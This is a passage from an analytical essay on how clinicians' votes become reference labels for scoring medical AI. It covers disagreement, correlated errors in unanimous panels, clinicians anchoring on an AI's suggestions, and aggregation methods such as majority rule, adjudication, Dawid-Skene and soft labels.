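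"Reducible" is a confusing name here, because a panel reading a fixed record can't ask the patient for the missing information and so can't reduce the uncertainty. The HealthBench result therefore partly supports the premise that disagreement reflects doubt about the case, since physicians disagreed more when the record left something out.

The support is weak for any individual item, though. Of the 8,526 items, 68% came from conversations with either kind of uncertainty. The rates in the table imply that this share was 78% among disputed items and 66% among undisputed ones, so knowing that two physicians disagreed raises the probability that the conversation was uncertain only from 68% to 78%. Disagreement within larger panels would probably be more informative, but the 13.2% dispute rate among items without uncertainty would still need another explanation.

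One likely reason that genuine medical ambiguity had no effect on disagreement is that the physicians were judging the AI's response, not the patient's condition. They could easily agree that a response had admitted the uncertainty, even if they would have disagreed about the diagnosis. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria, which may have been easier to apply to some kinds of conversation than others.

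A unanimous judgement that a diagnostic suggestion is relevant doesn't mean the diagnosis is clear. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced between pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Five sensible clinicians would vote 5-0 that each deserves consideration. The diagnosis would still be as uncertain as it could be, even though both relevance labels were secure.

### When clinicians disagree with themselves

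No physician graded the same HealthBench item twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate stable reactions from occasion noise. Researchers have collected repeat judgments in pathology, where 49 of the B-Path pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies again at least nine months after their first reading.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
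| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

The pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more than they agreed with each other. For atypia, they contradicted themselves 47% of the time and differed from one another 57% of the time, so about four-fifths of the disagreement would remain if the same pathologist gave both readings. The comparison is approximate because the figures for disagreement between pathologists include people who did not take part in the second round.

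Surgeons can be inconsistent too. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave their opinions on the same 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their residual, citing the pathologists' 53%. The pathologists' figures are consistent with a larger share, but reading a biopsy is very different from grading an AI's response, so the true share is unknown.

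Two other sets of repeated readings suggest that occasion noise depends partly on the case, and that evaluators should not simply average it away. In one, 102 radiologists read mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and typically changed their answer on 21% of them. In the other, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice and typically changed 13% of their answers. In both, readers were most likely to change their answers on the images that had divided the group the first time. They were also less confident about those images, although they didn't know how anyone else had answered. The rate of changed answers varied more between images than between readers.

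A simple model explains why clinicians disagree. Suppose a clinician reading an image notices a handful of clues and goes with the majority of them. If nearly all the available clues point the same way, any handful will give the same answer. If the clues are mixed, a colleague may notice a different handful and reach a different answer, and so may the same clinician months later. Tiredness may also change the answer, but mainly when the evidence is closely balanced.

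This is better evidence for the premise than anything in HealthBench, because it connects disagreement with how mixed the evidence looks to clinicians, though not with error. In the mammogram study, readers were also consistent about images that most of them got wrong. All the mammograms they read twice came from women without cancer, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for tumours.

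### What a 3-2 vote could mean

Suppose five dermatologists vote 3-2 that early Lyme disease is worth considering as the cause of a patch on a man's forearm. This split could have several causes, and each would show up differently in further data.

| Cause | What the split would mean | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The photograph doesn't show whether a tick bit him | Votes converge when the panel learns his history |
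| Medical ambiguity | Good dermatologists differ even with the full record | A larger panel with the full record stays divided |
| General leniency | Two of the five say no to most suggestions | Each rater's share of yes votes across many cases |
| Stable reaction to the case | Two of them rarely see Lyme disease and discount it | The same two vote no again, here and on similar cases |
| Day-to-day variation | All five could have gone either way | The dissenters change when the panel votes again |

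Repeating the vote is an especially good way to tell whether a split reflects settled opinions or day-to-day variation. Suppose each dermatologist would say yes on 60% of days. The same three would then vote yes and the same two no only about 3% of the time. If the split reflects settled opinions, it should nearly always recur. The evaluator can repeat only a sample. With 100 suggestions and five clinicians, presenting a random 20 again some weeks later would add 100 votes to the original 500. The sample should include unanimous suggestions, since the evaluator also needs to know how often clinicians change their minds about apparently easy ones.

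Clinicians can disagree for several reasons at once, and statistical methods can help separate them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to assessing AI ratings of language learners, compares two methods that would also suit clinicians. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, and how many raters or repetitions an evaluator would need. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates how strict each rater is and adjusts the scores for it. But generalizability estimates are imprecise when there are few raters, so five dermatologists would give only a rough estimate of how much dermatologists in general vary in strictness.

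Evaluators can also ask clinicians about their doubts directly, but they need to choose the question carefully. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge AI answers without any joint training. The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps uninformed guesses out of the vote split. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct (average kappa 0.61), helped by a reference answer on the screen. On difficulty, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, so one physician's view that a case is hard is a poor guide to whether others would find it hard. Borgohain and Mariathas propose the narrower question of whether any information is missing from the particular item. For example, if a dermatologist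 votes no on Lyme disease and adds "no history of a tick bite", the evaluator knows what to find out next.

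## When a unanimous panel is wrong

Unlike a split vote, a unanimous vote gives an evaluator no reason to look at a case again, so a mistake all five clinicians make will probably enter the reference label unnoticed. Such mistakes should be very rare if the clinicians are competent and err independently. If each is right 80% of the time, the vote-margin formula implies that about one 5-0 vote in a thousand is wrong. Studies that later established the true diagnosis suggest the real rate can be much higher.

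### Agreement checked against later evidence

In *Node-RADS in cervical cancer*, senior and junior readers judged from scans whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes of 439 patients, and the researchers checked their answers against tissue samples. The senior readers initially disagreed about only six patients. The published rates imply that they missed the cancer in 26 of the 110 patients whose nodes contained it and raised nine false alarms. They had therefore agreed from the start on at least 29 of these 35 wrong answers. If two readers made errors independently and disagreed this rarely, we would expect them to make the same mistake on about one patient in 20,000.

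The junior readers disagreed about 31 patients and missed the cancer in 50, so the group that agreed more was also more accurate. But nobody could have told from the senior readers' near-perfect agreement that they were missing almost a quarter of the cancers.

*Can Experienced Observers Differentiate between Lipoma and Well-Differentiated Liposarcoma Using Only MRI?* tested whether orthopaedic cancer specialists and radiologists could tell a harmless fatty tumour from a malignant one. Their kappa was 0.63, or "substantial" agreement, but only 69% of their diagnoses matched the pathology, when tossing a coin would have matched about half. If their errors had been independent, readers with that accuracy would have had a kappa of only about 0.15. The higher kappa implies that when one reader misdiagnosed a scan, another did too about 71% of the time. When two readers agreed, they were wrong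 about 27% of the time, compared with 31% for one reader alone, so the second opinion added very little.

A standard formula estimates how many independent raters a correlated panel is worth:

effective number of raters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *ρ* is the correlation between two raters' errors. In the fatty tumour study *ρ* was roughly 0.57, so five such raters would be worth about one and a half independent ones. The formula describes how well averaging cancels errors, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

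Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean low accuracy either. In *Assessing the accuracy of magnetic resonance imaging in identifying early rectal cancers*, three radiologists judged whether tumours were suitable for a limited operation. They all agreed in only 63.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.45, yet their consensus was right 81.6% of the time. A radiologist who called every tumour suitable would have been right about 75% of the time. Still, a reader who knew only the kappas would have expected the fatty tumour diagnoses to be more accurate.

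### Why separate votes can share an error

Evaluators usually try to make votes independent by having clinicians vote separately, so that they can't copy or persuade one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another. Voters may have the same evidence, concepts and methods, or work in the same distracting conditions. For example, five dermatologists may all see a photograph whose lighting hides the redness of a rash, and all may have learned to recognise it from pictures of pale skin.

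Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that Condorcet's theorem changes when panelists share evidence. As the panel grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 1. If one photograph in 20 would mislead even a very good dermatologist, recruiting 500 dermatologists can't raise the majority's accuracy above 95%.

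Once we know what a particular photograph shows, one dermatologist's mistake may not make another's any more likely, so their errors on that photograph may be independent. But if the photograph is misleading, each dermatologist is more likely to be wrong than right, and the assumption of competence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the assumptions of independence and competence. Clinicians may well be right in most cases, but an evaluator who treats their errors as independent is usually ignoring the cases they get wrong together.

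### How misleading cases limit trust in a 5-0 vote

Suppose that 5% of suggestions mislead all five clinicians on a panel, and that each clinician is right 80% of the time on the rest. Half of the suggestions in each group are relevant. Out of 10,000 suggestions, the panel will be unanimously right on about 3,113 of the 9,500 ordinary ones and unanimously wrong on about three. It will also be unanimously wrong on all 500 misleading ones. A 5-0 vote is therefore right in 3,113 of 3,616 cases, or 86%.

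| Suggestions that mislead everyone | 5-0 vote is right | 4-1 vote is right | 3-2 vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.985 | 0.80 |

More accurate clinicians would make unanimous votes more reliable, but only up to a point. If 5% of suggestions mislead everyone, a 5-0 vote is right 92% of the time when clinicians are 90% accurate on the other suggestions, and 95% of the time when they are always right on them. The limit is the share of suggestions that are not misleading, though it is somewhat higher if a few clinicians judge the misleading ones correctly.

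In this example, a 4-1 vote is more trustworthy than a 5-0 vote, because the dissent shows that the case does not mislead everyone. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect with witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They assumed that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that a small share of line-ups were so biased that witnesses would nearly always choose the suspect. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because ten fallible people would rarely all agree unless the line-up was biased. They note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges had unanimously condemned.

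Whether a 4-1 vote is more reliable than a 5-0 vote depends on how often clinicians agree on ordinary cases. Many cases are easy, so evaluators should not generally prefer 4-1 votes. Suppose that 5% of suggestions still mislead everyone, but the rest are the earlier even mix of easy and hard cases (95% and 60% accuracy). A 5-0 vote is then right 88% of the time and a 4-1 vote 86%. The 5-0 vote is again more reliable, but it is still far less certain than the vote-margin formula implies.

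An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone how many cases are misleading. The three additional radiologists who read the chest X-rays agreed with 98% of the original panel's unanimous votes about enlarged hearts, but they would also have agreed if the images had misled both groups in the same way. The evaluator needs outside evidence, such as biopsies or follow-up, for at least a sample of the unanimous labels. If a random sample of 300 unanimous labels contained no errors, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such labels were wrong. This check works for diagnoses but seldom for relevance judgements.

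### Images that defeated both neural networks and dermatologists

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading cases by training five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions from dermatoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). Every network misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been spread randomly across the images, they would have had at most about three in common.

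The networks had all learned from the same collection of images, so their shared errors might have come from their training. To check, the researchers asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists worked separately and did not see the labels.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
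|---|---|---|
| Images in the table of majority diagnoses | 152 of 190 | 74 of 80 |
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Cohen's kappa between majority and label | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Cino and colleagues describe 29.6% and 66.2% as the share of the dermatologists' assessments that were correct, but these appear to be the accuracy of the majority diagnosis, since their table of majority diagnoses gives the same figures (45 of 152 and 49 of 74). A reference label based on these votes would have been wrong for more than two-thirds of the difficult images that had a majority diagnosis. The majority missed all 14 basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer), usually choosing another cancer or a precancerous growth instead.

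The dermatologists agreed less on the difficult images, so their level of agreement gave some warning. But they still agreed with each other (0.275) more than their majority agreed with the label (0.08). On the control images, their majority agreed with the label more than they agreed with each other. We would expect this pattern if the difficult images often led several dermatologists to the same wrong answer.

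We would also expect this if the labels were wrong. An incorrect label makes every network that gives the right answer appear to fail, so a set of images that all networks "misclassified" could easily contain many labelling errors. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the labels for only one of their datasets, HAM10000. It supplied 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. They add that the other datasets report a high percentage of confirmed labels, and conclude that labelling errors probably don't explain the results. That seems reasonable, but the dermatologists saw only 190 images, so the 254 presumably come from the full set of 823. It is unclear how many of the 190 labels had been confirmed.

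Even a confirmed label depends on a pathologist's judgement. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists separately reviewed 792 lesions. They were unanimous on 53.5% of them. No diagnosis won a majority on 9.1%, and for those the most experienced pathologist decided the label.

The accuracy of 29.6% is a poor measure of dermatologists' work in general, since the researchers chose these images for their difficulty and the dermatologists could not examine the patients. The dermatologists also had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise inadequate. The study doesn't establish that the networks and the dermatologists gave the same wrong diagnoses. If they often did, scoring an AI against a panel's majority would count some of the AI's errors as correct.

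### Are clinicians who agree more also more accurate?

Agreement may be better at identifying good raters than at identifying good labels. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, measured how often each rater gave the same answer as every other rater, and called the average decision similarity. For two raters who answer yes/no questions with independent errors, the expected similarity is:

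similarity = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

When a question has two possible answers, two clinicians agree if both are right or both are wrong. A clinician with 90% accuracy will agree 74% of the time with a colleague who is right 80% of the time, and a clinician with 60% accuracy will agree with that colleague 56% of the time. But if the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the more accurate clinician will agree less often (42%) than the less accurate one (48%). Using agreement to judge accuracy therefore requires raters who are right more than half the time on average.

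Kurvers and colleagues tested whether clinicians whose diagnoses are more similar to their peers' are also more accurate, using two sets of cancer diagnoses. In the first, 101 radiologists had read 155 mammograms. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 12 months, and as cancer-free if no cancer appeared for two years. In the second, 40 dermatologists had judged whether 108 skin lesions were melanomas, and a panel of pathologists had examined tissue from every lesion. The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Accurate raters tended to make similar judgments, while inaccurate ones made different mistakes. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify the more accurate raters.

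An evaluator could use this relationship to find a weak panel member without knowing any correct answers. In simulations, it usually held when raters' errors were correlated, though more weakly. It can fail if the correlations differ between groups of raters or cases. For example, if three of five dermatologists trained at the same hospital and learned the same mistaken rule, they would agree with one another, and the two who didn't share the mistake would look like the weak members.

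Raters with the highest similarity were also no more likely to be right on cases where most raters were wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked". Selecting raters by similarity can therefore improve a panel's labels overall without correcting its unanimous mistakes.

Asking clinicians how confident they are may not expose these mistakes either. Koriat (2012) found in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that people's confidence in a judgement reflected how many others would make the same judgement, rather than whether it was correct. When most participants were wrong, following the more confident member of a pair gave worse results than following the better individual. Clinicians may differ from these ordinary participants in laboratory tasks, but high confidence on a 5-0 vote is probably less reassuring than it seems.

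### When clinicians have seen the AI's answer

Clinicians who rate an AI's suggestions all see the same ones, which may be another common cause of their errors. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, using data from a randomised trial at a Japanese university hospital. Twenty-two physicians read 16 case histories and wrote up to three diagnoses for each, with two minutes per case. Half also received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the correct diagnosis was missing from eight of the 16 lists.

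| | With the AI's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' diagnoses that were on the list | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| The same, where the list included the correct diagnosis | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| The same, where the list did not | 56.1% | 39.9% |
| Answers that included the correct diagnosis | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The last row comes from the trial's main report, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021). Seeing the list brought physicians' answers closer to the AI's by 15 percentage points but made almost no difference to their accuracy. In 14.8% of the answers from physicians who had the list, every diagnosis was incorrect and came from the list.

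The 39.9% figure also shows that physicians who never saw the AI's list still wrote down many of its wrong diagnoses, presumably because they worked from the same history as the AI, with no examination or test results. Some agreement between clinicians and an AI is therefore shared error even when neither has influenced the other.

The 15-point difference is only a rough estimate. Harada and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they treated the 975 diagnoses as separate observations even though only 22 physicians made them. The physicians also had no time to look anything up. The effect was largest among interns. When they could see the list, 79.3% of their diagnoses were on it, compared with 52.5% when they couldn't. Among attending physicians the figures were 63.7% and 56.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

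The trial did not report how often the physicians agreed with each other. Sadik, López-Urdaneta and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Artificial Intelligence Increases the Agreement among Physicians Classifying Focal Skeleton/Bone Marrow Uptake*. Ten physicians read scans from 48 patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and looked for spots that might mean the cancer had reached the bone or marrow. Six months later they read the same scans with an AI highlighting suspicious spots. The mean kappa between pairs of physicians rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

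The AI may have helped by drawing attention to spots that some physicians had overlooked. They evidently didn't accept all its advice, because it flagged 14 patients while the share of positive readings hardly changed (92 of 480 before and 96 of 480 after). But not every suspicious spot was biopsied, so the study can't show whether the readings became more accurate. The study also had no comparison group that read the scans twice without the AI. And the range of kappas widened from 0.25–0.80 to 0.19–0.94, so at least one pair of physicians still agreed very little.

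Advice from a computer can improve clinicians' agreement and accuracy together. In *Classification of follicular lymphoma*, 11 pathologists graded 20 cases before and after seeing a computer's output. They agreed unanimously on one case before and four after, and the share of readings that matched the reference grade rose from 56.8% to 67.3%.

When clinicians defer to the AI they are evaluating, their agreement partly reflects the AI's own output. Suppose half of an AI's suggestions are relevant, and five clinicians are each right 80% of the time when they judge for themselves. If each clinician instead accepts the suggestion without judging it 15% of the time, the share of suggestions with a unanimous yes rises from 16% to 20%, but a unanimous yes becomes more than eight times as likely to be wrong. The majority would approve 19% of the irrelevant suggestions, up from 6%. The panel would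 appear more certain and the AI would score better, although neither the AI nor the clinicians' own judgement had improved.

### What blinding can and can't repair

If the panel is making its own diagnoses, hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing them. In the main report of the Japanese trial, two researchers scored the physicians' answers without knowing which group had written them. This kept the scorers from favouring one group, but it could not undo the influence of the AI's list on the answers.

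Clinicians have to see a suggestion to judge whether it is relevant, but an evaluator can hide its source, its rank, and the AI's stated confidence and explanation. Mixing in suggestions from doctors and other systems makes the source harder to guess. The mix should also include some diagnoses that clearly don't fit the case, since a clinician who approves many of them is probably approving too readily.

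Hiding the source of a suggestion reduces both deference to AI and prejudice against it. But naming a diagnosis may make it seem more plausible, whoever proposed it. A clinician who would never have thought of early Lyme disease may start to see it in the photograph. Blinding can't show whether the suggestion helped the clinician recognize real signs or only made the diagnosis seem more likely. It also can't correct a misleading photograph or a gap in the panel's training.

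Asking clinicians to write down their diagnoses before they see the AI's suggestions may help. Thinking of diagnoses first may not be enough. Most of the residents in the Japanese trial said they had done so before checking the list, yet 69.9% of their diagnoses were on it, compared with 54.6% for residents who had no list. Written answers show the evaluator how many clinicians had already thought of a suggestion and how many approved it only after seeing it. If all five approve early Lyme disease and four had already listed it, the AI's influence can explain little of their agreement. If none had listed it, the suggestion may be a correct diagnosis they had missed or a mistake they accepted, and the evaluator would need the patient's later test results to tell which.

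## Turning votes into a reference

An evaluator has to choose a rule for turning clinicians' votes into a reference, and the choice can change an AI's score considerably. Suppose five clinicians vote on each of an AI's 100 suggestions and, as before, split 5-0 on 60, 4-1 on 25 and 3-2 on 15. The yes votes fall as follows.

| Yes votes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 48 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

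The AI's score is the share of its suggestions that are relevant.

| Rule | A suggestion with three yes votes and two no votes | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Relevant | 71% |
| At least four yes votes needed | Not relevant | 63% |
| Drop 3-2 votes | Left out | 74% |
| Keep only unanimous votes | Left out | 80% |
| Send 3-2 votes to an adjudicator | The adjudicator decides | 63% to 78% |
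| Keep the votes as probabilities | Counts as 0.6 of a relevant suggestion | 70% |

### Majority rule and stricter thresholds

With five raters and a yes/no question, a simple majority always gives an answer. Combining opinions also makes labels more repeatable. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) combined ranked lists of diagnoses from panels of three dermatologists, drawn from a pool of 14. The combined lists had a reproducibility of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for individual dermatologists.

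Majority rule can produce repeatable labels that are still wrong, and it gives the same label to a 3-2 vote as to a 5-0 vote. When the vote is 3-2, an AI gets full credit for matching the three clinicians and none for matching the other two, so the rule favours systems that share the majority's habits.

Requiring four yes votes helps keep bad suggestions from being approved, but it counts doubtful suggestions as AI errors. Suppose again that each clinician is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. Majority rule would accept 94% of the relevant suggestions and 6% of the irrelevant ones. Requiring four votes lowers these figures to 74% and 0.7%. An AI that made only relevant suggestions would therefore score about 74%.

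The stricter rule rejects every suggestion with a 3-2 vote in its favour. If half of all suggestions are relevant, 80% of these are relevant too. The rule makes more sense for an AI that lists many unlikely diagnoses, since a 3-2 vote for relevance is then probably wrong.

### Dropping disputed items

An evaluator can instead leave out the 3-2 votes, or keep only the unanimous ones. This usually makes the test easier, because cases that divide clinicians tend to be hard for AI too. In Rikhye (2024), *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, an AI's first three diagnoses included the panel's answer 82% of the time when all three dermatologists agreed and 63% when they disagreed completely. The published shares of cases imply an overall rate of about 72%, so keeping only the unanimous cases would have raised the score by about ten percentage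 points without any improvement in the AI. In a second dataset, the same filter would have raised the score only from about 69% to 72%.

Keeping only unanimous votes may not make the labels more accurate. In the earlier example where 5% of suggestions misled the whole panel, majority labels would be right about 90% of the time, but unanimous labels only 86%. The filter removes many ordinary suggestions that the majority judged correctly, but keeps every suggestion that the whole panel got wrong.

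Some studies drop difficult cases before counting the votes. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* excluded cases that most of the dermatologists judged to be undiagnosable or to show several conditions. This is understandable when a photograph is too blurred to use, but the resulting score is little guide to how the AI would handle such patients in practice.

Filtering can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* required each dermatologist's separate diagnoses, but the dataset merged all three lists into one without showing who had given which. The researchers tried to reconstruct the separate lists and kept 78 of 318 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case, lower average confidence and a less clear consensus than the 240 they left out. Evaluators should therefore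 compare the cases they keep with the ones they remove, whatever the reason for removing them.

### Adjudication

With adjudication, a 3-2 vote goes to a further expert or back to the panel for discussion. Discussion can uncover evidence that a vote would miss, such as the small invasive cancer that two of the three B-Path specialists had overlooked.

However, another adjudicator might decide differently. Suppose a new clinician, also right 80% of the time, settles each 3-2 vote alone. If half of the suggestions are relevant, the majority in these votes was already right 80% of the time, so adjudication doesn't make the labels more accurate. A second adjudicator of the same ability would disagree with the first on 32% of these suggestions. Adjudicators who are right 90% of the time would improve the labels, but two of them would still disagree on 18%.

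It is better to count an ordinary adjudicator as a sixth vote. If the adjudicator sides with the majority, the label is 94% likely to be right. If not, the votes are tied 3-3 and the evidence favors neither side, which the evaluator couldn't tell from the adjudicator's answer alone.

Relevance judgements may have no right answer for an adjudicator to find. If 60% of qualified adjudicators would approve a suggestion, two chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. The adjudicator's own standard then becomes part of the reference. In the example of 100 suggestions, an adjudicator who approved anything plausible could give the AI a score of 78%, while a very strict one could give it 63%. The evaluator can find out how much this matters by having a second adjudicator settle a sample of the same disputes without seeing the first one's decisions.

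Researchers have tried to make adjudication more systematic. Mike Schaekermann led two studies in 2019, one on structured adjudication of medical data and one on a tool for remotely settling grades of diabetic eye disease. Stutz and colleagues, including Schaekermann, cite the second study as an example of a costly procedure that generally can't resolve inherent uncertainty.

They also discussed some of their most uncertain skin cases with two dermatologists, which took considerable time. The dermatologists attributed most disagreements to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few to inexperienced or careless raters. The exercise was informal and covered only cases chosen for their uncertainty, but it suggests that discussion would often produce an agreed label without making the diagnosis clearer.

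### Estimating each clinician's error rates

Majority rule gives every clinician the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the correct answer for each patient. An evaluator can then give more weight to the more accurate clinicians.

Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the method, describes two alternating steps. One step uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be the true one for each item. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The full method estimates how often each clinician gives each answer for each true answer, so it can distinguish a clinician who approves too many suggestions from one who approves too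 few.

Suppose clinicians A, B, C, D and E vote on 40 suggestions, and a majority votes yes on half of the suggestions in each row below.

| Suggestions | Votes |
|---|---|
| 14 | All five agree |
| 24 | One clinician dissents: C, D and E do so eight times each |
| 2 | A and B vote against C, D and E |

1. **Start with the majority labels.** A and B match them on 38 of the 40 suggestions, or 95%. C, D and E each match them on 32, or 80%.

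2. **Reconsider each suggestion.** A clinician who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and one who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. On the two 3-2 votes, A and B contribute 19 × 19 = 361 to one side, while C, D and E contribute 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to the other. The two dissenters are therefore right with probability 361/425, or 85%.

3. **Re-estimate the clinicians' accuracy.** Since A and B were probably right on the disputed suggestions, their estimated accuracy rises to 99.2%. The estimate for the others falls to 75.7%.

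4. **Repeat until the figures settle.** The probability that A and B are right on the disputed suggestions rises to 99.8% in the next round. The method eventually estimates that A and B are always right and that C, D and E are right 75% of the time.

The label for a 3-2 vote now depends on who cast the votes, and here it matches the minority's vote. But the near-certainty of the result is unjustified. A and B voted identically on all 40 suggestions, which raises their estimated accuracy because the method assumes that clinicians' errors are independent. If A and B shared a mistaken rule, the reference would include their mistakes.

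The method also assumes that a clinician is equally likely to err on every case with the same true answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses a table of such error rates to simulate nine dermatologists' votes on each of about 25,000 skin images. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated errors depend on the diagnosis and not on the particular image, so the simulated dermatologists would disagree about an obvious melanoma as often as about a subtle one. According to *Deep learning from crowds*, later researchers extended Dawid and Skene's model to allow for differences in difficulty between cases.

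An evaluator also needs to know who cast each vote. If a dataset gives only the vote split, or merges the clinicians' diagnoses into one list, the evaluator can't apply Dawid and Skene's method.

### Keeping the votes as probabilities

An evaluator can keep the share of votes for each answer instead of choosing a single answer. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) proposes this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Scans, surgery and tissue samples often give conflicting results, and experts tend to say how strongly they suspect the disease. If three radiologists interpreted an ultrasound sign differently, the label would record the spread of their opinions.

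This rule turns a 3-2 vote for yes into 0.6, which is the share of the panel that said yes, not the probability that yes is correct. It also gives a unanimous vote a probability of 1, even when the whole panel is wrong.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested whether keeping vote shares would change which AI models look best. They used two common measures. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Average precision gives more weight to whether the images ranked highest are positive. In the "soft" versions of both, an image with a 3-2 vote counts as 0.6 of a positive image and 0.4 of a negative one. If *p* is an image's share of yes votes and the model ranks image *j* above image *i*:

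soft AUROC = sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all such pairs / (total of *p* × total of (1 − *p*))

Suppose a model ranks three images by their vote shares of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. With majority labels, its AUROC is a perfect 1. Its soft AUROC is (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / (1.6 × 1.4), or 0.89, even though no other ranking could score higher. Soft scores are therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but a soft score below a model's ordinary score doesn't mean the model is worse than the ordinary score suggested.

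Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on 13 tasks from three datasets. The table shows the number of tasks on which the leading network changed when the researchers switched to soft measures.

| Dataset | Tasks | Leader changed (AUROC) | Leader changed (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENHANCE (skin lesions) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| VinDr (chest X-rays, three annotations each) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
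| CheXpert (chest X-rays, eight annotations each) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the CheXpert test for an enlarged heart, for example, the network EfficientNet-b0 had the best average precision with majority labels (0.531, against 0.493 for VGG-16). With soft labels, VGG-16 led by 0.491 to 0.480. On a fourth dataset, CleanPatrick, used to test methods for finding faulty images and labels, the same method was best throughout.

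Some of these changes are very small. When Lionetti and colleagues re-ranked ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard, the model with the best AUROC for enlarged hearts fell to sixth on the soft version, but it was only 0.004 behind the new leader. The ENHANCE results are less relevant to clinicians' disagreements because students supplied the annotations. That dataset's ordinary labels came from applying a fixed cut-point to the average rating, so some of the difference may reflect the choice of cut-point.

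The researchers then resampled the annotations 1,000 times to check how much the rankings depended on who labeled each image. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than the ordinary version on eight of nine tasks, but soft AUROC did so on only three. Keeping vote shares seems to make comparisons less sensitive to a single changed vote, at least with average precision, but it can't show which network would be better for patients.

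### Scoring an AI against many possible references

A vote share of 0.6 from five clinicians is uncertain because another five might have split differently. Stutz and colleagues account for this by scoring an AI against many references compatible with the votes. In the published version of their paper, *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, they set aside uncertainty about what the categories mean, which they had counted as inherent in the earlier version.

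Their method first turns the votes into a distribution over "plausibilities", the probabilities of each possible answer. If the raters vote 3-2 for yes, one draw might give yes a plausibility of 0.65 and another 0.45. How widely the draws vary depends on a reliability parameter, which represents how much the evaluator trusts the raters. In the simpler of their two models, this parameter acts like the number of raters, so a higher value keeps the draws closer to 0.6.

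Annotation certainty is then the share of draws whose top answer is the most common one across all draws. For a yes/no vote, the simpler model gives the following values.

| Vote split | Reliability 5 | Reliability 10 | Reliability 50 | Unlimited reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
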